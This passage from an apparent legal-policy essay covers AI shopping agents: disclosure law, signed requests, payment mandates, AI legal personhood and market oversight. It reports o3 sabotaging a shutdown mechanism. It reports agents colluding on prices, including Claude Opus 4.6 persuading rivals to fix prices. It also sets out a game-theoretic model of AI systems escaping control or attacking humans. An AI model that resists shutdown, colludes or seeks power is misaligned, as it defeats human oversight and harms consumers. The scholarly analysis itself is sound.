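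The experiment probably exaggerates how exposed a real shopper is. One small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every role, which may have made the buyer's behaviour easier to interpret. The researchers set the limits using their own judgement of what such people would pay, and the sales assistant never used its estimates to raise a price. An agent that buys at a posted price also doesn't need to discuss its user's life with a seller. Maya gave her agent a number but no details about her life, which was the safer kind of instruction in this experiment.

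### Anonymity, discrimination and proof

In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) see anonymous agents as a protection against discrimination. They imagine an agent that shops through its own account, pays with a single-use card and has the goods sent to a parcel locker. A seller that cannot tell who the buyer is or where she lives cannot charge her more or steer her towards worse products because of her race. The seller's software also cannot discriminate accidentally by using her postcode as a stand-in for race.

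The same anonymity could make discrimination harder to prove. In a typical American case, a customer has to show that a seller treated her worse than a similar person outside her group, or that an apparently neutral policy had a worse effect on her group as a whole. Either claim requires records of who the customers were. She must also put plausible facts in her complaint before she can demand the seller's documents. Mukherjee and Chang argue that those facts will not exist if every customer is an anonymous agent.

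Both halves of the argument are overstated. The paper acknowledges that an address, a payment record or a device's technical characteristics could undo the anonymity. The headphone experiment suggests that an agent's questions may also reveal its user's circumstances, even when nothing else does. That experiment measured willingness to pay and did not test whether a seller could infer race or religion, but income is related to both.

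Proof would be harder to find, but still possible. A regulator could send a shop pairs of agents whose invented users differed in one respect, then compare the prices they were offered. Chen and colleagues did much the same when they changed only the label on a request. Such tests would be better at detecting a seller reacting to something in the agents' behaviour than a policy with unequal effects. If a shop refused to deliver to parcel lockers in certain neighbourhoods, for example, someone would still need to know who lived there to show that the policy affected groups unequally.

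The people with the most to gain from an anonymous agent may be the last to get one, because it costs money and takes some skill to set up. Sellers could still profile anyone without one. Mukherjee and Chang suggest public subsidies for that reason. They also compare a ban on agents to the laws that made free Black Americans carry papers before the Civil War, because both demand identification as a condition of taking part in ordinary life. The comparison is strained, since a shopper whose agent is turned away can usually still buy the goods herself. They are right, though, that a shop requiring every buyer to identify herself regains the information it would need to discriminate.

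### Disclosure duties in current law

UNCITRAL considered including a disclosure duty in its 2024 model law on automated contracting but decided against it. It did not want contracts made by software to carry different requirements from contracts made by people. Article 9 instead preserves any disclosure duties in a country's other laws, such as those on consumers, personal data or AI. The drafters said such laws might cover, for example, the identity of the party using the system, notice to people that they are dealing with an automated system, operation logs and reports of malfunctions. They also recognised that a party may not have this information if an outside company runs the system.

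California has had a bot-disclosure law since 2019, but it would rarely apply to Maya's agent. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or purchase, or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. An agent that places an honest order doesn't deceive anyone about what the order contains. The law would be more relevant if an automated account posed as a student with little money to negotiate the price of a second-hand washing machine. It also defines a bot as an account whose activity is all, or almost all, automated, which may not describe an account that Maya often uses herself.

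Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies even where there is no deceit. Since 2 August 2026, a company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people has had to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If Maya's agent sent questions to a human merchant in France, the merchant should learn that software had written them. If the agent dealt only with a checkout program, there would be no person to inform.

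Both laws therefore address the fact that the buyer is software, but neither requires an agent to reveal its principal or its instructions. Some private contracts go further. Amazon's terms, for example, require agents to identify themselves to its store even when no employee is watching.

### How an agent can sign its requests

Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests, which would let a website check an agent's label. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a method known as Web Bot Auth. In outline, it works as follows:

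1. The agent provider creates two matching keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When Maya's agent wants to load a page, it prepares a short text containing the marketplace's web address, the place where the provider publishes its key, and the times when the text was created and will expire. It can add a number that it will never use again.
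3. The agent's software combines this text with the private key to produce a signature, and sends both with the request.
4. The marketplace looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the text or signed it with a different key.
5. The marketplace rejects a signature that has expired. It can also reject a number it has already seen, so that nobody can copy an old request and send it again.
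6. If everything matches, the marketplace knows which provider's key signed the request, and decides whether to admit the agent.

A signature proves that the request came from a particular provider's software and reveals nothing about Maya. Small developers can use signatures too, because they can publish a key without owning a recognised block of internet addresses. But a dishonest provider can also publish a key, so a seller would still need a certificate or some experience of the provider before trusting it. A signature also doesn't oblige a marketplace to let the agent in, and a marketplace that wants to block all agents could recognise honest ones even more easily.

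### Payment mandates

A mandate, which is a signed record of Maya's permission, can show what she wanted to buy, while a signed request does not. Google published one such scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. In that version, a shopper who would not be present for the purchase could approve an "intent mandate" beforehand, setting out what she wanted and on what conditions. Maya's would cover one washing machine at up to $700 and expire the next morning. Her device would sign it, and a separate "payment mandate" would show the card network that an agent was involved.

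The marketplace's checkout could automatically compare the agent's order with this mandate, but the check would be reliable only if the mandate were worded carefully. She would need to specify whether the agent could buy a service plan, and to limit the number of purchases as well as the price of each.

If the seller can read the mandate, it also learns the most Maya will pay. To prevent this, the seller could commit to an offer first. The marketplace would sign an offer of a particular machine for $590. Maya's bank would compare the offer with her mandate and reply only that she had authorised it. The marketplace would get the assurance it needs without learning that she would have paid another $110.

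### Proving authority without giving a name

The same approach can keep Maya's name private. Pattison and colleagues would allow anonymous authorisation for browsing, and a digital credential could extend it to purchases. Suppose Maya's bank has checked her identity and issues a credential with three entries: her name, that she is an adult, and that she has authorised this agent to shop.

In one common design, the bank adds a different random number to each entry and uses a formula to turn the result into a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse. The bank signs the list of codes and gives Maya's agent the original entries and random numbers. To prove that she is an adult, the agent shows the marketplace the signed list, the entry about her age and that entry's random number. The marketplace runs the formula itself and checks that the result is on the list. It sees a code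 for her name but cannot turn it back into "Maya".

If the agent used the same signed list everywhere, sellers could compare records and recognise her as the same customer. The bank could prevent this by issuing a batch of single-use credentials. But a seller that limits each person to two tickets for a concert needs to recognise repeat buyers. The bank could give each customer one code that works only for that concert, so the seller could enforce the limit without learning customers' names or linking the purchase to their other purchases.

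Said's case is harder to accommodate. The theatre could give the issuer its list of barred people, and the issuer could confirm that a buyer was not on it. Someone would have to check those lists for abuse, because the chapel owners in *Nash v. Dix* could have submitted the names of the Catholic committee. The theatre's list would also have to identify people precisely enough to avoid barring someone else named Said.

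The issuer could keep a record linking each credential to a customer, so that a court could identify a buyer accused of fraud. Mukherjee and Chang propose a similar system in which agent providers hold the records and release them only on a judge's order. The risk is that the issuer could track everything Maya buys. If agents could present credentials without contacting the issuer at the time of purchase, the seller would know what someone had bought and the issuer would know only who held the credential. A bank that both issued the credential and handled the payment would still see where she had shopped, so a separate issuer would protect her better.

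## Agents that would buy on their own account

Suppose Maya puts $2,000 in a digital wallet, tells her agent to buy second-hand appliances and resell them at a profit, and then dies. Nobody else knows about the agent, so it keeps trading. A month after the funeral, it orders a washing machine for $650.

When Maya died, the balance in the wallet became part of her estate. Anything the agent buys with that money also belongs to the estate, including the washing machine, even if the executor doesn't know about it. If she left no will and no relatives, her property will usually pass to the state.

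It is less clear whether the order binds the estate. In American law, a human agent's actual authority ends when the agent learns of the principal's death, but the software has received no notice of Maya's. UNCITRAL's model law attributes an order to the person who uses the system, but Maya was dead when this order was placed. A court might attribute it to the instructions she gave while alive, or to an executor who found the agent and left it running. If the order binds the estate and the payment fails, the seller can claim against the estate along with Maya's other creditors. If it binds nobody, the seller can probably take the machine back but must refund any payment. The seller cannot sue the agent in either case.

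The agent no longer has a principal, but it would become a buyer only if the law treated the $2,000 as the agent's own money and the $650 as its own debt.

### Legal personhood in parts

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and owe duties in law. It need not be human or conscious, and it need not have every right that humans have. A company can own property, make contracts and go to court, but it cannot marry or vote. A newborn baby can own a house but cannot sell it. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two people to act on its behalf.

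A legislature could give an AI agent some powers and withhold others. To buy a washing machine on its own account, an agent would need to be able to own property, make contracts and be sued. It would also need the power to sue, or it could not enforce the contract if the machine never arrived.

Companies are the usual model for AI agents that would buy on their own account. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that a company remains the same legal actor even after all its shareholders, managers and employees have changed. But people still make its decisions. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person.

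Lawyers were discussing software in this role long before it could buy anything. Kolt calls Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) the seminal article. Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who holds property in her own name for someone else's benefit. One objection was that an AI could not compensate the beneficiaries if it mismanaged their money, and Solum suggested that insurance might solve this. Another was that an AI might lack the judgement to handle events the trust's founder had not foreseen, which depends on what the particular AI can do. Solum also considered whether an AI could claim constitutional rights. He thought people would have good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved like one in every way and its inner workings turned out to resemble those of a human mind.

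Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), distinguish dependent from independent legal persons. A dependent person, such as a company or a small child, can act in law only through someone else. Chopra and White argue that legislatures could give software this status whenever it was useful, as they did with companies. An independent person acts for itself, and software would qualify only if it had the competence of an adult, understood and obeyed its legal obligations, responded to punishment, and could make contracts and control money. They see no requirement here that software could never meet. Maya's agent would need independent status because it has nobody to act for it.

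### A company with no members

In work published from 2014 onwards, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software might not need a new statute. It could use a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form whose owners are called members. Maya could have set one up before she died:

1. She forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She signs an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rules, under which the LLC does whatever the software decides.
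3. She transfers the $2,000 to the LLC.
4. She resigns, and the operating agreement provides that the LLC will continue without members.

The software would control a legal person, the LLC, though it would still not be one itself. The LLC could own the washing machine, owe the price and sue the seller.

The main legal obstacle is the last step. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that an operating agreement can change, because the act does not list it among the rules that members may not alter. But the act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it would be odd for one to remain in force after every member has left. Matthew Scherer and other critics doubt that courts would accept Bayern's reading, and no reported decision appears to have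 tested it.

As Arbel and colleagues recount, the law professor Lynn LoPucki thinks that companies run by algorithms would be useful mainly for crime, and wants to ban them. These companies might also register wherever the rules were weakest. Even an honest company could buy on credit and then lose its money, and the seller would find no shareholder who had put in capital and no director who had approved the order.

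### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the most developed argument for giving AI systems market rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries would make humans safer. Their argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious or deserve anything.

The argument concerns systems much more capable than a shopping agent. These systems have some goals that humans do not want them to have and can anticipate how humans will react. They are also moderately powerful, meaning they might escape human control but could not defeat humanity easily or without risk.

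The first premise is that such a system and its owner have reason to fear each other. Under present law an AI is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it. An owner gains by replacing a system that pursues the wrong goals. A system that can plan will foresee this and try to prevent it, because it cannot achieve its goals once it has been deleted. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with invented payoffs:

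| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Against an attacker it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and against a peaceful opponent it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. The threat of legal penalties would do little to deter the AI, because it already expects humans to delete it.

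The next premise is that a simple right not to be deleted would be unreliable. Suppose this right lets humans make the AI work for them but stops them from treating it too badly. If the AI gets 1,500 from obeying, it does better than the 1,000 it would get from fighting. Humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone, so both sides accept the arrangement. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and that would leave humans with less than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because everything it gives the AI comes out of their share.

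Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and either side can stop trading and attack at any time. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack. Contract rights make these trades possible because a court can enforce each trade, whereas no court could enforce a promise not to start a war. The AI also needs property rights, or someone could take its earnings. It needs the right to sue for injuries because otherwise people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

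The calculation ignores that people usually value future gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a note that including this would generally just increase the number of trades needed for peace to beat a surprise attack, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3/0.0006, or 5,000, so peace never beats an attack. At a discount rate of 5% a year, daily trades would be worth about 22,000, but weekly trades only about 3,200. The argument therefore holds only if trade is frequent or valuable, as well as peaceful.

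The argument also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves $200 by paying an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI with too few computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and keep the chips for more valuable work. If the AI were short of energy, however, the argument would fail because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and they also accept that, even with rights, each side will attack if it expects the other to.

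Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly answers Toomey's argument that courts have no good reason to enforce deals between machines with no person behind them. Their reason is human safety, which could justify enforcing an AI's contracts even if the AI has no mental states. This reason is less persuasive for a deal between two own-account agents that never affects a human.

The proposal also does not give AIs a right to enter the marketplace. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs deal with "all willing counterparties", so a seller could still refuse to deal with one.

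### Does the agent have stable interests?

The prospect of future trade can restrain an agent only if the agent will want roughly the same things later. Arbel and colleagues trace an AI system's goals to its training data, the rewards it received in training, its provider's standing instructions, its user's request and its surroundings. They argue that the resulting goals belong to the system, because no human fully chose or knows them. But on this account, a new instruction or software update can change those goals, much as an update changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's shopping preferences.

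Tests in which AI models resist being shut down give mixed evidence on whether models have something to lose. Arbel and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. This suggests that a model can act as if it had something to lose. However, o3 resisted less when the researchers told it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. The model is now old, and newer ones may behave more consistently. Still, a lender would want better security than an interest in staying on that changes with the wording of a prompt.

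If the provider can retrain Maya's agent overnight, the agent also owns its wallet only in name. To make that ownership real, the law would have to stop the provider from changing or switching off its own software, which is a much larger step than letting an agent buy appliances.

### Do sanctions reach it?

If the agent owes $650 and has $300 left, the seller can recover $300 at most. It will recover nothing if the agent has already moved the money to another wallet. A court cannot send software to prison, and the threat of deletion will not deter an agent that regards its copies as good replacements.

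Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights makes it possible to punish them. Once a system has money and can make contracts, the law can fine it or exclude it from certain kinds of business. They would sometimes set penalties far above the immediate harm, based on how much a violation helped the system escape control. This might deter a wealthy AI with long-term plans, but it would do little for a seller owed $650 by an agent with an almost empty wallet.

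Requiring a deposit or insurance would protect sellers better. But an insurer would want to inspect the agent, limit its spending and stop it after a serious mistake. Someone would then control the agent and pay for its errors, much as a principal would.

### Would rights let agents accumulate power?

An agent that can own property can save money, which it could spend on computing power to improve itself or on political influence. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger and would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also impose duties on AIs, such as recording how they use computing power and reporting to regulators.

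They argue that rights make matters worse only if the AI starts out moderately powerful, can use its rights to gain more power, and becomes strong enough to attack humans while losing little. They consider this less likely than the conflicts that rights would prevent. But this judgement depends on their premise that, without rights, conflict with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain. If people could control such systems by other means, giving them money would only add a danger.

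Their treatment of weaker systems has a similar problem. They argue that rights would make little difference to an AI that humans can easily control. If money would turn an AI into a threat, they say, the AI was probably moderately powerful already. This makes the claim true largely by definition, and a legislature would have to decide which kind of AI it was dealing with before granting any rights. Under either description, the argument gives little reason to grant rights to shopping agents like Maya's, which don't pose a danger that trade is needed to prevent.

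### Which copies are one agent?

A seller also needs to know which agent it is dealing with. Suppose Maya's agent makes 17 copies of itself to compare washing machines. One copy orders a machine on credit, then stops running. The other 16 are still running, and one has $2,000. The seller would like to treat all 17 as a single debtor, but they might be 17 separate debtors, most of them with no money.

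Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. An agent shopping for a person mostly needs thin identity, but one buying on its own account needs thick identity because there is no responsible human to find.

They explain why with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two people. Now suppose each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will happily confess to Betty's wrongs and transfer her money to Betty before a court can take it. To deter these twins, the law would have to punish them together. How the law should count agents therefore depends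 on what they want.

It is difficult to tell which software agents count as the same buyer. Copies may share a goal or compete with one another. A group may include models from several companies, and its members may exist for only a few seconds. An agent can also change gradually through updates until nothing of the original remains. Researchers cannot reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, and two copies can behave alike for different reasons.

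Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the problem with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. It would hold property, make contracts and answer lawsuits in its own name. Anything done with its digital key would count as the corporation's act, however many copies of the AI were involved. The AI holding the main key could issue more limited ones, such as one for purchases up to $100.

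They expect each A-corp to become a coherent agent through its own incentives. An AI that controls the main key will avoid sharing it with systems that have other goals, because those systems could spend the A-corp's money on something else. An A-corp that shares its key this way too often will run out of money and disappear.

Competition of this kind may eventually drive out badly run A-corps, but a seller with an unpaid invoice bears part of the loss when one fails. It also rewards A-corps that keep their money, and those are not always the ones that obey the law. The owners would normally lose only what they had invested, but courts could hold them personally liable if, for example, they had given the A-corp too little money for its business or used it to hide a fraud.

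An A-corp, a company that software runs for human owners, would have handled Maya's death quite well. The company would own the $2,000 and the washing machine, and would owe the machine's price. Her shares would pass to her heirs, who could shut the company down. But this works because people own the company, and it does not give the software a right to trade for itself.

### Opposition and current law

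The European Parliament considered a more direct approach in February 2017. In a non-binding resolution on robotics, it asked the European Commission to examine several ways of paying for damage, including compulsory insurance. Another option was to eventually give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", making the robots themselves responsible for the harm they caused.

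More than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields opposed the idea in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of personhood fitted. A robot with the status of a natural person might acquire human rights, while one with the status of a company would still need humans to represent and direct it. The point about companies describes current law well, but it does not show that a legislature could not create a new model. The proposal went no further, and in 2020 the Parliament called for any reform to start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

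On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. The warning applies most clearly to an agent with no owner. A company could release such an agent with a small budget, benefit from its trading through a side arrangement, and leave the agent's creditors with nothing to collect. A legal requirement for a human owner or adequate insurance would reduce this danger, but limited liability would still leave some losses with the people the agent harmed.

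Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Their laws also deny personhood to things such as animals or natural features. These laws would prevent a court in those states from treating Maya's agent as a person. They do less to stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person there is the LLC, not the software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

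AI systems can be registered without being made legal persons. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha and colleagues propose to register them as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified legal person. If Maya's agent were on such a register, her death would leave its entry without a responsible person, which would be a reason to suspend the agent until someone took responsibility for it. That would protect sellers without deciding whether software can own anything.

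As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to let an AI system own property or make contracts in its own name. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it is not known to have given Sophia either power. Kolt argues in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) that agents will nevertheless become "consumers" of law in practice, as they negotiate licences, sign contracts and perhaps prepare lawsuits. For now, they can do these things only in the name of a person or company.

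## What each option does to oversight

Rules about who may enter a market also affect how well anyone can supervise what happens there. For purchases by AI agents, oversight depends on four questions:

1. Can anyone trace a transaction to a person or company?
2. Can a court or regulator make that person or company pay for the harm?
3. Can anyone stop the activity in time?
4. Can a regulator see the total pattern?

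If Maya's agent orders seven washing machines by mistake, only tracing and payment matter much, because the mistake affects only her, the seller and perhaps the agent provider. When thousands of agents act at once, their speed and the combined pattern of their actions matter as well. Stock exchanges have the longest experience with that problem.

### Machine traders on stock exchanges

Most investors cannot send orders straight to a stock exchange and must trade through a broker that is a member. By 2010, some American brokers were letting clients' computers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's identifier. With what traders called "naked" access, nobody checked these orders first, and a broker might not know about trades it was legally responsible for.

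The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned naked access in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. Under the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a broker's systems must check every order before it reaches the exchange and block any order that exceeds a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks like a mistake because its price is far from the current one. The broker generally must control these checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

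The SEC was worried about speed because some algorithms could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a faulty one placed 1,000 orders a second for two minutes, with an average order of 300 shares at $20, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC had already proposed the rule when, on 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. The SEC cited the crash as an example of how quickly an error might spread.

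The European Union adopted broader rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), known as MiFID II. An exchange must be able to reject clearly erroneous orders, halt trading and, in exceptional cases, cancel trades. It must also be able to identify which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm created each one and who initiated it. Regulators can ask for this information. *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, the part of the directive that covers trading firms, requires firms that use algorithms to tell regulators. A firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange is also responsible for their compliance.

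The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm to test an algorithm before using it or substantially updating it, and a designated person must approve the change. The firm must also set limits beforehand on the number, price and value of orders, and record who made each material change and when. It needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. To cancel the right orders, the firm must know which algorithm or client sent them.

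### How well the trading rules work

The Market Access Rule was in force when Knight Capital, a large American broker, installed new code incorrectly in the summer of 2012. The SEC (2013) found that on 1 August Knight's system sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened that day, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC, Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving its system with those entering it, so the case is better evidence of poor compliance than of a badly designed rule.

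Controls can also work only partly. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a $444 billion order. The firm's systems blocked $255 billion and passed the remaining $189 billion to an algorithm, which began selling it in portions. The trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion of sales, and some European share indices fell briefly at about the same time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup £27.8 million and criticised it for having no block that would have rejected the entire order.

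The checks may have benefited ordinary trading. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examines the last part of the American rule, which took effect in November 2011. The checks slowed orders slightly and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Traders who post standing offers to buy and sell then had more time to update their prices, and the cost of trading fell. The study did not measure how many errors the checks prevented.

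Supervisors report mixed results from existing rules. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) concluded in 2021 that the EU regime had "overall delivered on its objectives", according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021). A closer review in 2024 found that most firms checked orders before sending them, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes their practices as often divergent and "not always robust". In the United States, the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, found firms still setting unreasonable credit and capital limits 15 years after the SEC adopted its market access rule.

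Two of ESMA's warnings apply to shopping agents. The first is that a program can split a large order into small ones that each pass the limit, so firms should also check the running total. A $700 cap on each of Maya's purchases has the same weakness. The second is that several small updates can add up to a major change in behaviour that nobody has tested.

### Where the comparison with shopping fails

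The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) estimates that the Market Access Rule applies to about 500 brokers and that each spends 160 hours a year complying. A regulator can inspect that many licensed firms, but anyone with a computer can run a shopping agent such as OpenClaw. The nearest equivalent to a broker is the agent provider, which could check orders before they leave its system, but a hobbyist's agent may have no outside provider.

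Share trading passes through a limited number of venues, and American regulators have a database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, that combines orders from different exchanges. Online shopping has thousands of sellers, each of which sees only its own orders. Card networks see payments to many sellers, but they usually see the shop and the amount, not the product.

Errors are easier to recognise when goods are standardised. Ordinary shares in a company are identical and their current price is public, so a badly priced order is easy to spot. Washing machines vary, and an order for seven may be a landlord's rather than a mistake. Exchanges can also cancel trades by changing records, whereas a shop has to get the goods back.

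Agent providers have weaker incentives than brokers to prevent software errors. Knight Capital, a broker, lost its own money when its software failed. If a provider's agents buy too much, the provider loses little unless someone makes it pay. Its users pay for the goods, and other shoppers may find none left.

MiFID II also lets the exchange and the regulator learn which algorithm sent an order without requiring that the trader on the other side be told. In online shopping, the platform that receives an agent's identity may also be the seller that sets the price. Copying the trading rules without separating these roles would give sellers information meant for supervisors.

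### Identifiers and incident records

Researchers have proposed similar tools for agents outside finance. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as shared technical systems, external to agents, that influence how agents interact with the world. They compare it to HTTPS, the protocol that protects connections to websites. Agent infrastructure would connect an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, shape how the agent deals with others, and help people detect and repair harm.

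Each agent could have an identifier linked to information about its provider, its user and any safety certificate. If agents used separate internet channels, an operator could halt their traffic without cutting off people. The proposal also includes incident reports and "rollbacks", or ways to undo what an agent has done. A marketplace could build a simple rollback by holding agents' orders briefly before shipping them.

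Investigators would need more than an identifier to work out why an agent failed. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Chan, an incident might result from the way a developer built the system, from something in its surroundings such as a malicious web page, or from a misunderstanding of the user's request. To tell these apart, investigators would need activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. If 40,000 agents made the same mistake, the record of software updates would be an obvious place to start.

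Identifiers may also fail to settle who is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally answerable for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. The paper proposes a registry to fill this gap, with a "legal kill switch" for ending an agent's authority. The switch would still need to be connected to the agent's software or payments, since a program can keep sending orders after its legal authority has ended. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement can keep up with agents' speed and scale.

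### Patterns that appear only in aggregate

Suppose a million households use shopping agents, which together buy an average of 50 packs of a particular medicine an hour. The typical deviation from that average, known as the standard deviation, is:

√[N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × c)]

N is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of buying a pack in a given hour, and c is the correlation between any two agents' choices. In this invented example, N is one million and p is 0.00005, so the agents buy an average of 50 packs an hour. If they choose independently, c is zero and the typical deviation from that average is about seven packs. A correlation of only 0.001 raises the deviation to about 224 packs without changing the average. A pharmacy that had planned for independent customers could easily run out.

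Agents that run on the same model are likely to behave alike. If many households had shopped with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the update that reversed its preference between rows of products would have shifted all their purchases together. Using models from several companies may protect against this less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The test did not involve shopping, but it suggests that agents from different companies could make the same mistake.

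Agents can also act alike for good reasons. Pattison and colleagues hope users' agents will find shared grievances and coordinate complaints or a switch to another service. So a regulator that sees thousands of agents cancel the same subscription should not assume they have malfunctioned.

Sellers' agents pose a different problem if they keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents, reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had persuaded rival agents to fix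 prices in a simulated vending-machine business.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from how their prices changed, and the software was not a language model.

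American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but sellers that merely watch and match one another's prices usually break no law. To find out whether software has weakened competition, a regulator needs prices from several sellers over time. Posted prices are easy to collect, but if buyers' and sellers' agents negotiate privately, most of the evidence will be in their logs.

### A faulty update and 40,000 orders

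Suppose online pharmacies normally sell 50 packs an hour of an over-the-counter children's allergy medicine. One evening, an agent provider releases a faulty update. Within an hour, 40,000 household agents, including Maya's, each order one pack at $12. The orders total $480,000 and use up a supply that would normally last more than 33 days. Each of 200 pharmacies receives 200 orders in that hour, instead of the usual one every four hours.

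No single order looks wrong. A pharmacy can see the rush but might think pollen levels had risen or a competing product had sold out. The greatest harm may fall on families who need the medicine and can't find it, and refunding Maya's $12 would not help them.

The table shows each option alone, without any extra law on safety or reporting. In the last column, the buyers are 40,000 agents buying on their own account, not for households.

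| | Equal access | Differentiated terms | Principal disclosure | Own-account agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone trace the orders? | To households, but perhaps not to the faulty update | To the provider too, if sellers require identification | To the provider and households, if sellers can verify the disclosure | To wallets or agents, perhaps not to a person |
| Can someone be made to pay? | Households for the goods; the provider only under other law | The provider, if sellers require insurance or a promise to pay | Victims know whom to pursue, but have no guarantee of payment | Only from the agents' own funds |
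| Can anyone stop the orders in time? | Mainly the provider | Each seller can pause the provider's agents | Sellers can identify the fault sooner, but may lack the power to refuse orders | Perhaps a payment company |
| Can a regulator see the total pattern? | No | No, though a large platform sees part of it | Only if someone combines the disclosures | No |

Under equal access, the pharmacies know who ordered the medicine because they have delivery addresses. They may not know that agents placed the orders, or that the agents all came from one provider. Under the usual rules on attribution, Maya would probably owe the $12 and have to try to recover it from the provider. A limit of one pack per household would not help, because each household ordered only one. The pharmacies could stop selling to everyone, but that would turn away a parent whose child needed the medicine. Only the provider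 could stop the faulty agents without blocking other buyers, and it might not notice the problem that evening.

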